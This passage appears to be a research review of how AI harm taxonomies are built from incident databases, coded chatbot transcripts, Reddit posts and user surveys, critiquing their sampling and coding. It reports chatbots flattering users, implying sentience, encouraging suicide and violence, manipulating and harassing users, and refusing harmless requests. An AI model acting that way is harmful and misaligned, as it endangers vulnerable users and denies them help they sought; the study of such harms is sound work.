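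The group tested the draft in a purpose-built tool that showed the members' disagreements and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two coders. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents.

The process was unusually open, but the people who did the crowdsourced testing were also building the taxonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders had not yet tried it. If agreement rises under these conditions, the definitions may have become clearer, or the volunteers may have learned how their colleagues think. Also, 39 incidents are too few to test 69 subcategories thoroughly.

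### What 499 generative AI incidents contain

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) took incidents from AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 in which a generative system was at fault. It left out the OECD monitor because the monitor selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly.

For each incident, the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Their codebook for harms combined the categories of Abercrombie and colleagues, those of Weidinger and colleagues, and a taxonomy of privacy risks. Two researchers trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and settled all their disagreements by discussion.

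The resulting taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failures in four categories. The numbers below add up to more than 499 because the failures can overlap.

| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
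| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Harm to autonomy was the most common category, largely because of deepfakes that impersonated people. Most incidents hurt someone who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake nude image. An earlier study of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found that most harmed the person using the AI and that most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between generative and older AI. That is plausible, but the earlier study used language models to code the incidents, so the method may explain some of the contrast.

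The databases may also have influenced the result. Li and colleagues suggest that the harms their sources miss, such as addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. A company that loses money to a deepfake of its chief executive makes the news more easily than a person who gradually stops seeing friends. Better data on users could substantially change the balance of harm between users and third parties.

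### Which harms become news

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that AI caused it. A record of it must survive and reach a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must meet the database's definition.

Losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and a biased credit score has a 50% chance. Then 53% of the chatbot cases (0.9⁶) enter the database, compared with 1.6% of the credit cases (0.5⁶). If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain 34 chatbot cases for every credit case.

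Incident databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers than harms that are slow, private or spread thinly over many people, especially in poorer or more remote communities. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which sorts 202 privacy and ethics incidents into 13 types, notes that cases known only inside companies and governments are also missing or under-represented.

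Mengesha and colleagues estimated the gap between recorded and actual cases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in AIID and 77 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained of the 77 after they removed duplicates and general articles. Using figures from OpenAI, they estimated about 4 million such conversations that year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. A bad reply also does not always lead to injury. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, very few of these conversations would have their own entry.

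The databases also cover harm to workers unevenly. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 entries in the OECD monitor on events that affected US workers between January 2023 and August 2024. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword and judged 57 to be about labour. Identifying these was harder because one journalist might present an incident as a labour dispute while another barely mentioned the workers.

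Gradual job losses are harder still to record. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker scores the severity of one incident at a time, which means it misses harms like labour displacement that accumulate gradually over a large number of events.

Changes over time are ambiguous for similar reasons. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A growing share could mean that a harm is spreading or that editors have become more interested in it.

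### Classification by language model

Hand annotation could not keep up with the growth of AIID. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* counted 279 new incidents in part of 2025, more than annotators had classified in total under either CSET's taxonomy or GMF.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, April 2025) describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, to apply taxonomies to the whole database. The model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only a structured list of harms because commentary in the original articles had led to errors.

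Spot checks of the MIT AI Incident Tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points is a big error on the tracker's current five-level scale. The tracker's team now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is reassuring only to the extent that the experts agree.

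An automatic tool also makes it easier to change the categories, because the model can apply a new one to every incident without human annotators having to reread them all. The first version of the severity scale had ten categories, based on CSET's taxonomy, and none was for psychological harm. It could have rated Jacob Irwin's lost income but not his breakdown. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

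One set of labels in the AI Incident Database marks 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and only 12 as "other". Slattery and colleagues used "other" for at least a fifth of entries when they coded risks from published documents. The difference may arise because news stories make intent clearer than academic papers do, or because the model rarely chooses "other" even when intent is unclear.

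### What a recorded incident can prove

Defenders of incident databases can reply that even a biased sample shows that a harm occurs. Incident 72, for example, shows that a translation error can lead to an arrest, even if such cases are rare. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded cases as a lower limit on the true number. Expert lists can't provide this evidence for harms that experts only anticipate.

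Incidents can also reveal harms that experts missed. Li and colleagues found one, which they call "overburdening ecosystems", that was absent from the literature they reviewed. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated stories that they stopped accepting online submissions.

The reply is good, but it requires at least one well-documented case in each category. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts allegations, and when reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. They coded the decision as wrong, though the dog may have been dying anyway.

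A harm with no recorded incidents may still be common. Li and colleagues left such harms out of their published overview but kept them in the full codebook. A safety team that used only the overview would have no reminder to test for them.

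## Taxonomies built by coding chatbot conversations

Most conversations in which a chatbot harms someone are never recorded in an incident database, so some researchers collect conversations directly and build categories from what the user and the chatbot wrote.

### How coding works

Researchers who study interviews, diaries or chats often organise them by qualitative coding. A code is a short label for something that recurs in the text, such as "agrees with the user's belief". A typical procedure goes like this:

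1. Two or more people read the same sample and label whatever seems relevant.
2. They compare their labels and discuss the passages they labelled differently.
3. They merge codes that overlap and split codes that cover too much.
4. They write up the agreed codes as a codebook.
5. They try the codebook on new material and revise it until new material adds no new codes.
6. They apply the final version to everything, often with the help of a language model.

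In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), two of the authors labelled chats with AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. They worked through ten rounds of 100 messages, and the team merged or split codes after each round. The final taxonomy has five categories for the user's messages, such as help-seeking, and seven for the chatbot's replies, such as agreement with a belief.

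Saturation is the point at which new material adds nothing. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, trace the idea to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss and find that researchers use four versions of it. Some researchers stop when the categories of their theory are fully developed, and others when no new codes appear. A third group starts with a fixed list of codes and stops when the data illustrate each one well enough. In the fourth version, which applies mainly to interviews, researchers stop when they keep hearing the same comments.

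Saunders and colleagues point out that a claim of saturation, in any of these versions, is a prediction about material nobody has looked at yet. Glaser and Strauss told researchers to seek out groups as different from one another as possible before relying on saturation. A team that reads a single forum may reach saturation for that forum and still know little about users elsewhere.

### Replika screenshots from Reddit

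For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used chats that people had already made public, because private chats are hard to obtain. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for users of Replika, a companion app. The posts included about 40,000 images, mostly screenshots of conversations. Software extracted the text and identified the speaker by position, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, each paired with the post it appeared in.

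The team took the categories for its first codebook from earlier AI harm taxonomies, including Hoffmann and Frase's, and these described outcomes such as emotional harm and financial loss. When two researchers tried the codebook on 400 excerpts, they found that it didn't cover manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. The team started again, this time classifying the chatbot's behaviour, and borrowed several categories from research on human relationships. The new codebook had 12 behaviours, and the team added a thirteenth after further coding.

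The two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, found harmful behaviour in 454 and reported that they had reached saturation. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, code the rest using the definitions and examples. In total, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) counted as harmful.

| Category | Behaviours | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression | 34.3% |
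| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | (not subdivided) | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse, biased opinion | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse, self-harm and suicide | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | (not subdivided) | 4.1% |

The total is probably too high. The researchers found harm in 23% of the excerpts they coded by hand, while the model found it in about 30% of the rest. Because the hand-coded excerpts were a random sample, the two rates should be about the same. At the researchers' rate, the whole collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts.

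The list of 13 behaviours may also be incomplete, despite the saturation. A behaviour that occurs in one excerpt in 2,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 2,000 (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The full collection would still contain about 18 examples, but GPT-4o labelled excerpts using a list that would not include that behaviour.

Some categories sound like harms but contain only talk about them. One example under privacy violations is Replika's statement that it had probably sneaked into someone's house and used a hidden camera, which it could not have done because it has no body. Most of the physical aggression took place in roleplay, where Replika might type that it was shooting the user in the head. Such messages can be upsetting, but an expert who lists "privacy" or "violence" as a risk of AI usually means something else.

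Zhang and colleagues also classify the part the AI plays, by asking who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI took part.

| | The AI takes part or assists | The AI encourages or allows |
|---|---|---|
| The AI starts it | Perpetrator: insults the user unprompted | Instigator: brings up drug use and makes it sound normal |
| The user starts it | Facilitator: offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily | Enabler: cheers on a user who mentions jumping off a building |

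The roles are meant to help assign responsibility. If the AI is a perpetrator, the developer has to answer for what the system did, and if it is an enabler, for the lack of safeguards. The rows are fairly easy to tell apart because the excerpt usually shows who raised the subject, but the columns are harder. Replika told the would-be drinker that it would be a "pleasure to help" and told the suicidal user "LETS DO IT!!!" Both replies are verbal encouragement, and it isn't obvious why only the first counts as taking part.

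These excerpts are also partly user reports, because users chose which exchanges to share and where each screenshot began and ended. In one popular challenge, forum members gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, which presumably accounts for some of the antisocial behaviour. The user's reaction can also determine the category. Sexual advances generally counted as misconduct if the user objected, so the same message from Replika could be coded as harmful in one excerpt but not in another.

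### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on far fewer users, only 19, but includes much more of what each one wrote. Some answered a survey the team advertised, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which left 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

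Five members of the team began by reading the only three complete logs they had at the time and sampling the others to build a list of themes, which a psychiatrist on the team helped refine. They consulted the diagnostic criteria for psychotic disorders and two questionnaires that clinicians use to rate symptoms, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale and the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, for ideas about how delusions usually present. They didn't use these to score or diagnose the users, but some codes resemble clinical categories. For example, one code covers the chatbot telling users that their ideas have cosmic significance, which resembles the content of a grandiose delusion.

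The first list had 53 codes. Over several rounds, the team cut it to 28 based on both how worrying each behaviour was and how often it appeared. This rule can keep mild behaviours that are very common, such as paraphrasing the user, and rare ones that are dangerous, such as helping with self-harm. Behaviours that are both mild and rare tend to drop out. The final list therefore depends on the team's view of what is worrying as well as on the logs.

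Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message against the relevant codes, with the three preceding messages as context. The shares below are averages across the 19 users.

| Group | Codes | Most common code in the group | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% of chatbot messages |
| Delusional content | 8 | Chatbot talks of awakening, emergence or similar themes | 42% of chatbot messages |
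| Relationship | 4 | User expresses friendship for the chatbot | 22% of user messages |
| Mental health | 2 | User expresses isolation | 1.6% of user messages |
| Self-harm and violence | 8 | Chatbot discourages violence | 0.4% of chatbot messages |

More than 70% of chatbot messages had at least one sycophancy code. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot implied that it was in all but one of the logs. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to express romantic interest.

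The study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots without harm, so it is hard to know how unusual its findings are. For example, it codes a chatbot's summary of what the user has just written as sycophancy, but chatbots do this in many harmless conversations too. Moore and colleagues accept this point and don't offer the codes as a way to tell delusional chats from ordinary ones.

The figures on violence should be read with even more caution. Gemini flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and judged that only 82 did. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, 17% in one place and 33% in another. Only two users wrote more than four of these messages, so either figure mostly reflects how chatbots answered a handful of people. The results are still alarming, because one of the 19 users wanted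 to kill OpenAI employees and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### A ready-made list tried on donated chats

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, by contrast, had their categories before they coded any conversations. They wanted to separate how people rely on a companion chatbot from what happens to them as a result, so they built two lists from two literature searches.

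The first list has 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that is compulsive or exclusive or that weakens a person's independence. The team drew these from 44 papers and stopped when further papers added nothing new, so it reached saturation in the literature, not in the chats. The second list has 35 relational harms, including sadness, loss of autonomy and divorce, from 69 papers, many about human friendships, romances and therapy.

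The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues dropped people who had sent only screenshots and removed 41 transcripts that were entirely roleplay, which left 114 conversations from 110 users. Three to five people coded each conversation turn by turn, and a label stayed only if most of them supported it. They recorded a harm only if the text linked it to the AI, so a user telling the chatbot about a miserable week at work did not count.

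They found overreliance behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%) and relational harm in 12 (10.5%). The 14 behaviours include treating the AI as a friend and sharing personal information, which the paper illustrates with a user who mentions that their parents have been fighting. The team says that no single behaviour shows a problem and that what matters is how the behaviours combine, so the 63.2% doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of these users relied too heavily on a chatbot.

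The two lists also overlap. "Emotional dependence" on the AI is listed as an overreliance behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, and the two appeared together 11 times. Some of that co-occurrence probably comes from the definitions. If so, it is weak evidence that overreliance leads to harm, and the team doesn't claim that it does.

Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared. Most of those that did were either dependency or feelings a user might express in the chat, such as anger or sadness. The only harm to a user's wider social life was one instance of divorce.

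### Why transcripts produce categories of behaviour

All three studies ended up describing behaviour more than consequences, though their starting points differed. Zhang and colleagues started with outcomes but dropped them. Nguyen and colleagues took their list of harms from the literature, and more than a third of its categories had no examples. Moore and colleagues drew their codes mainly from the logs, and all 28 describe something a user or a chatbot wrote.

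Chat logs record what a chatbot says more reliably than what happens to the user. A coder can quote the message in which a chatbot claims to be conscious, but a lost job, like Jacob Irwin's, is in the log only if the user mentions it, and people in trouble may stop writing or write about other things. Recovery is probably even harder to see, because someone who has recovered may no longer use the chatbot. Moore and colleagues had almost no data on diagnoses or later mental health. Several participants had spoken to journalists, whose reporting confirmed events described in the logs, but that evidence came from outside the chats.

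Interviews can fill some of the gap. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had been through delusional spirals, many of them participants in the chat-log study. Their themes include "real-world actions" and "disruptions", which have no counterpart among the 28 codes. Accounts from other people can also help, since a partner may know about a lost job that the user never mentioned to the chatbot. Of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 90 came from someone other than the user, most often a close relative or a partner.

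Some harm happens inside the conversation and is visible in the transcript, as when a user responds furiously to an insult. But Zhang and colleagues also counted behaviour that could lead to harm when nobody had complained, so their total of 10,371 excerpts is not a count of actual harms.

Transcripts show the order of events, which people often misremember, and behaviour that the user had no reason to report. Flattery, for example, is the most common kind of behaviour in the full logs, but none of the 13 Replika behaviours covers it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Replika agreed with almost anything and discuss this as a danger, but they did not make it a category. The difference may be partly due to technology, since the Replika posts end in March 2023 and GPT-4o came later. People may also be more likely to post screenshots of a chatbot that shocks them than of one that flatters them.

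Categories of behaviour are also convenient for testing, because a chatbot's replies can be checked for them but not for outcomes such as divorce. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, gives them to current chatbots, and has a language model check the replies for behaviours on a list of 16 codes. It found that chatbots still show these behaviours.

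Even among transcript studies, though, "behaviour" can refer to the user's side of a conversation or the chatbot's. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name, and he got angry. Nguyen and colleagues coded the user's side, as distress that the AI had stepped out of its role. In the Replika taxonomy, the natural label would be disregard, which describes the chatbot's side. That category already includes a very similar case, in which a user said their daughter had been bullied and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work.

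### Whose chats, and what counts as one case

None of the three samples can show how common these harms are among chatbot users in general. The Replika study covers one app and only those members of one forum who chose to post. The 19 users were included because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. The bias among the donors is harder to guess. Almost half of the people surveyed declined to share their chats, and they may have been the ones with the most painful or embarrassing material. All the donors were English-speaking adults, so the sample also excludes teenagers like those at the centre of some of the best-known lawsuits.

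The length of the record also affects which harms coders can find. In the donated data, half of the chat histories with usable dates spanned about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show someone repeatedly trying and failing to quit. Compulsive return to the AI appeared only once, but with records this short, we can infer very little from that about how many people feel unable to stop.

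The studies also treat roleplay differently. Zhang and colleagues included it, while Nguyen and colleagues removed transcripts that contained only roleplay because a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. Removing them is reasonable, but it can miss harms that develop from roleplay. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

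Finally, how common a harm appears depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. In the donated chats, 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of user turns contained an overreliance behaviour, and five conversations contained 61% of those turns. The unit can also change which behaviour ranks first. Treating the AI as a real companion appeared in the most conversations (58), while sharing one's private life had the most instances (608, in only 35 conversations).

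The effect is stronger when a few people write most of the text. One of the 19 users in the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed accounts for 31% of the messages, while another contributed only 125. If chatbots sent about half of the messages, they expressed romantic interest in roughly 23% of theirs. For the same code in the same logs, the rate is 9% when each user counts equally, and 14 of the 19 users (74%) received at least five such messages.

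## Taxonomies built from what users report

A chat log ends with the conversation, but users can also describe what happened afterwards. Researchers have gathered such accounts from unprompted social media posts, a survey, and a report form on a support group's website. People who post choose their own subject and words, whereas the questions in a survey or form suggest at least some of both and can strongly affect which harms look common.

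### From 5.7 million posts to 12 categories

Rowe and colleagues wanted a method that could detect a new harm within days. To find Reddit posts about AI harm, they first labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write a filtering prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. They ran this prompt on a sample of posts from May and June 2026 and picked the 1,000 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with the highest share of posts about AI harm. After refining the prompt on another 310 posts, they applied it to 5.7 million posts written in those subreddits since January 2025. The filter kept 575,000 posts, about one in ten.

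The team checked 50 posts that the filter had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 70% really were about AI harm. The team also reports that the filter found 97% of the genuine posts, but that figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts. In the full collection, the filter rejected nine times as many as it kept. It wrongly rejected one post in the sample of 50, and at that rate it would have missed about 100,000 posts overall and found only about 80% of the genuine ones. (This is a rough estimate, since it depends on a single post.)

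The model then built the taxonomy in stages:

1. It summarised each post and extracted short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks". This gave 1.6 million concepts.
2. It merged the concepts in batches of 200 to remove duplicates and differences in wording. After a repeat of this step, 43,000 were left.
3. The team ranked the merged concepts by how many posts mentioned them and kept the top 20,000.
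4. A single prompt gave the model all 20,000 and asked for a two-level hierarchy with two to eight subcategories in each category.
5. The model went back to the full posts and gave each one every label that it was at least 70% certain about.

The whole project cost about $3,500 in model fees, so other teams could easily repeat it on a different forum.

| Category | Posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
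| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | Failure to follow instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform governance and moderation | 77,704 | Over-censorship |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | Exposure of personal information |
| Algorithmic bias | 70,157 | Unfair management of gig workers |
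| Financial harm and scams | 65,094 | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Smart device malfunctions |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Prompt injection and jailbreaking |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | Imitation of artists' styles |

### How the settings shape the categories

Eleven of the 12 categories have exactly four subcategories, and intellectual property has three, although the prompt allowed anything from two to eight. Harms are unlikely to divide so evenly, so the total of 47 probably reflects how language models write lists more than what Reddit users complain about.

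The ranking step removed more than half of the merged concepts before the model drew up any categories. It ranked them only by frequency, so a rare harm was no more likely to be kept if it was catastrophic. (The team that coded delusional users' chats also considered how worrying each behaviour was.) In the final prompt, the model had to group 20,000 concepts into a few dozen subcategories, an average of more than 400 each, so even a concept that survived the ranking could be absorbed into a broad subcategory. The smallest subcategory, plagiarism, has 1,324 posts, so a harm that several hundred people described could easily have no category of its own.

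The filter was meant to keep posts about harms that hadn't happened yet only if the writer clearly expressed distress. This helps explain why anxiety about AI accounts for half of the posts on psychological distress. It also means the filter should have rejected a calm post predicting that AI will concentrate power in a few companies, but kept a frightened post making the same prediction.

The last prompt also called for a mechanism for each subcategory, so the definitions contain technical causes that the people posting could not have known. For example, the definition for automated hiring gives "biased training data" as the cause, which a rejected applicant cannot inspect. The model presumably added that cause from what it had learned in training.

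Some categories also overlap. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a user's complaint could have fit under grief for a lost companion, unilateral changes to a service, breakage caused by updates, or general frustration. Allowing several labels per complaint avoids a forced choice but doesn't make the categories more distinct.

A study with fixed categories shows how much the choice of categories can affect the results. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also used Reddit, collecting 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. A language model then sorted the problems that users described into the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI set out by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These require a system to be safe, valid and reliable, fair, secure, accountable, explainable and protective of privacy.

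The NIST category "valid and reliable", which roughly means that the system does its job correctly, accounted for 18,863 of the 32,302 items the model extracted, or 58%. In the taxonomy by Rowe and colleagues, the same complaints could go under hallucinations, technical glitches, tool errors or frustration. Li, Ma and colleagues looked for themes from the bottom up, but only after the model had assigned a NIST category to each problem. A report of grief for a chatbot would have had to go under "safe" or be left out. The two studies cover different periods, and only the one by Li, Ma and colleagues includes comments, so the choice of categories may not explain all of the difference between their results.

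### The check against the MIT list

The crosswalk that Rowe and colleagues made to the MIT AI Risk Repository shows which of its 24 subdomains their method had missed.

| MIT domain | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
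| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The coverage rate is 54% if only full matches count and 88% if partial matches count too. The lower figure is safer to use because several of the partial matches are weak. The MIT subdomain on competition between AI developers counts as partly covered because Reddit users complain about misleading hype from vendors. The subdomain on AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones counts as partly covered because users complain about runaway agents and chatbots that ignore instructions. These complaints are relevant, but someone worried about an AI takeover would learn little from them.

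The three subdomains with no match are the concentration of power, environmental harm and AI welfare. Rowe and colleagues found some posts about the missing and partly covered topics, but too few to justify a subcategory. They point out that people on Reddit mostly write about themselves, and over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting. One person cannot easily connect a power plant's emissions to a particular chatbot. The filter's treatment of calm predictions may also have contributed to the gap. Many of the documents in the MIT collection mention environmental harm, so the gap is not limited to obscure topics.

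In the other direction, Rowe and colleagues name four harms that they consider missing from the MIT list:

- algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly
- the use of people's data to train models without their consent
- the extra work that falls on employees when managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion

Rowe and colleagues' own crosswalk matches the first two to MIT subdomains on unequal performance, job quality and the devaluation of human effort, so they are finer divisions of topics already on the MIT list. The third matches only loosely, through vendor hype. Seven of the 47 Reddit subcategories have no counterpart in the crosswalk, though the researchers weren't scoring it in that direction. The seven are grief, anxiety about AI, predatory lending and the four kinds of user frustration. Rowe and colleagues regard frustration as mostly a matter for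 ordinary product improvement.

Grief is the best example of what this method can add. It accounts for 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of the total. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. They appeared within days of each change, much sooner than an expert review could have responded. But more than half came from three subreddits, so the size of a peak may partly reflect how active those communities were.

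Longer trends are harder to interpret. Posts about AI harm increased over the 18 months, but the team chose its subreddits based on their content in the last two months. A subreddit that was full of complaints in early 2025 and then went quiet would probably have been left out, which could make the increase look steeper than it was.

### A survey that asks about circumstances

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 adults who had experience of mental health problems and said a chatbot had affected them badly. Nearly all came through UserTesting, a platform that pays people for feedback on products. They provided 290 usable accounts, 70% of them about ChatGPT. About half said the effect had interfered with their daily activities.

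Two researchers read a quarter of the responses and drafted categories. Four then refined them and the whole team agreed on the result, which consists of three lists:

| List | Categories | Main groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviours | 19 | Harmful content, manipulation, violations of trust, poor delivery | Refusing to help, excessive agreement, emotional insensitivity |
| Psychological impacts | 21 | Effects on AI use, behaviour, emotions, sense of safety, mental health and identity | Over-reliance, social withdrawal, existential crisis |
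| User contexts | 15 | Personal background, psychological state, purpose and setting | Past trauma, low income, seeking companionship |

The list of contexts is unusual, and it helps explain why the same reply can hurt one person and not another. Late at night and in withdrawal, one participant asked a chatbot for help with alcohol abuse. It directed them to a suicide hotline, and they felt alienated and foolish for asking. Another said a chatbot kept recommending therapy they could not afford.

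For these users, the safeguard was part of the harm, even though a safety tester might well mark both replies as correct. Rowe and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale, with 24,513 posts about chatbots and platforms that censored harmless material. A developer who tests only for dangerous answers would miss this kind of harm and might make it worse by adding more refusals.

The survey's questions probably influenced the categories too. Participants first described their experience in their own words, then ticked options from lists of 15 behaviours and 12 impacts. Nine of the 12 impacts reappear almost unchanged among the final 21, including erosion of trust, loss of agency and friction in human relationships. The other 12 final categories, such as existential crisis and regret over using technology, were not among the options, so the open answers clearly added a lot. Those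 answers were also partly prompted, because the survey had already defined psychological harm with examples such as anxiety, reduced self-esteem and social isolation.

Chandra and colleagues then held three one-hour workshops with seven people who represent mental health communities. In the first, they showed participants a list of harms from published taxonomies and asked what was missing, before asking for comments on their own draft. They revised the taxonomy afterwards. The workshops were a useful check on whether the categories made sense to people with relevant experience, but a weaker test of whether people who had never seen an earlier list would come up with the same categories.

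### A report form and its effect on the answers

For *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, clinicians at King's College London coded reports submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. They removed duplicates, blank forms and reports with too little detail from the 237 received, leaving 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people.

These reports include consequences that chat logs tend to miss. The clinicians found social isolation in 56.8% of them, relationship breakdown in 33.0%, hospitalization in 21.1% and job loss in 16.8%. Someone in Jacob Irwin's position could have ticked boxes for delusions, hospitalization and job loss on the same form.

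However, the users and the people close to them gave very different accounts. Isolation appeared in 30.5% of first-hand reports and 84.4% of second-hand ones. This difference of 53.9 percentage points was the largest the clinicians found.

The two groups filled in different questionnaires. Both included "Isolation" in a list of harms to tick, but only the second-hand form also asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, with answers from "Yes, significantly" to "Not at all". Only parents or partners therefore had a second chance to report isolation if they hadn't thought to tick the box.

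Other differences between the two groups suggest that the questions mattered a great deal:

| Finding | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports | Which form asked about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Box on both, direct question on second-hand only |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | Second-hand only |
| Use of the chatbot for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% | First-hand only (what they first used it for) |
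| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | First-hand only (how the chatbot responded) |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | Both |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% | Both |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | Neither |

When only one form included a direct question about something, that form produced the higher figure, whichever group filled it in. The figures were fairly close when both forms included one. The direct question therefore probably explains a good part of the difference in the isolation figures.

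Differences between the forms are unlikely to explain the whole gap between first-hand and second-hand reports. Neither form asked about loss of insight (a person's failure to recognise that their beliefs are part of an illness), yet it was much more common in second-hand reports. That makes sense, because people who have lost insight have trouble recognising it in themselves. Isolation may be similar, since a user who talks to a chatbot all day may not feel isolated even when the relatives they have stopped talking to notice the change.

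The clinicians also suggest that second-hand reports may describe more severe cases. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the rates in the hospital figures are similar. Asking the same question about isolation on both forms would be a simple way to test how much the wording matters.

The outcomes a project finds depend partly on who reports them. All four deaths by suicide were necessarily reported second-hand, while users themselves reported all eight recoveries. All 11 divorces also appeared in second-hand reports, many of them from partners. A project that accepted only one kind of report would have missed some of these outcomes entirely.

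### Who reports, and what they can know

User reports are a good source for harms that are too private or too ordinary for the news. One Reddit user had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, deleted the account and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. No journalist would have heard about this, and the chat log would not show the fear because it began after the chat ended. Reports can also come from people who never used the system, such as patients whose doctors use AI to take notes.

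Like the chat samples, though, these reports can't show how common a harm is among users in general. Chandra and colleagues accepted only people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and paid most of them about $10, which gave people a reason to remember a bad experience. Everyone who reported to the Human Line Project already believed that AI had harmed them or someone close to them. Reddit users can post without reporting a harm, but people rarely start a thread about a chatbot that worked normally.

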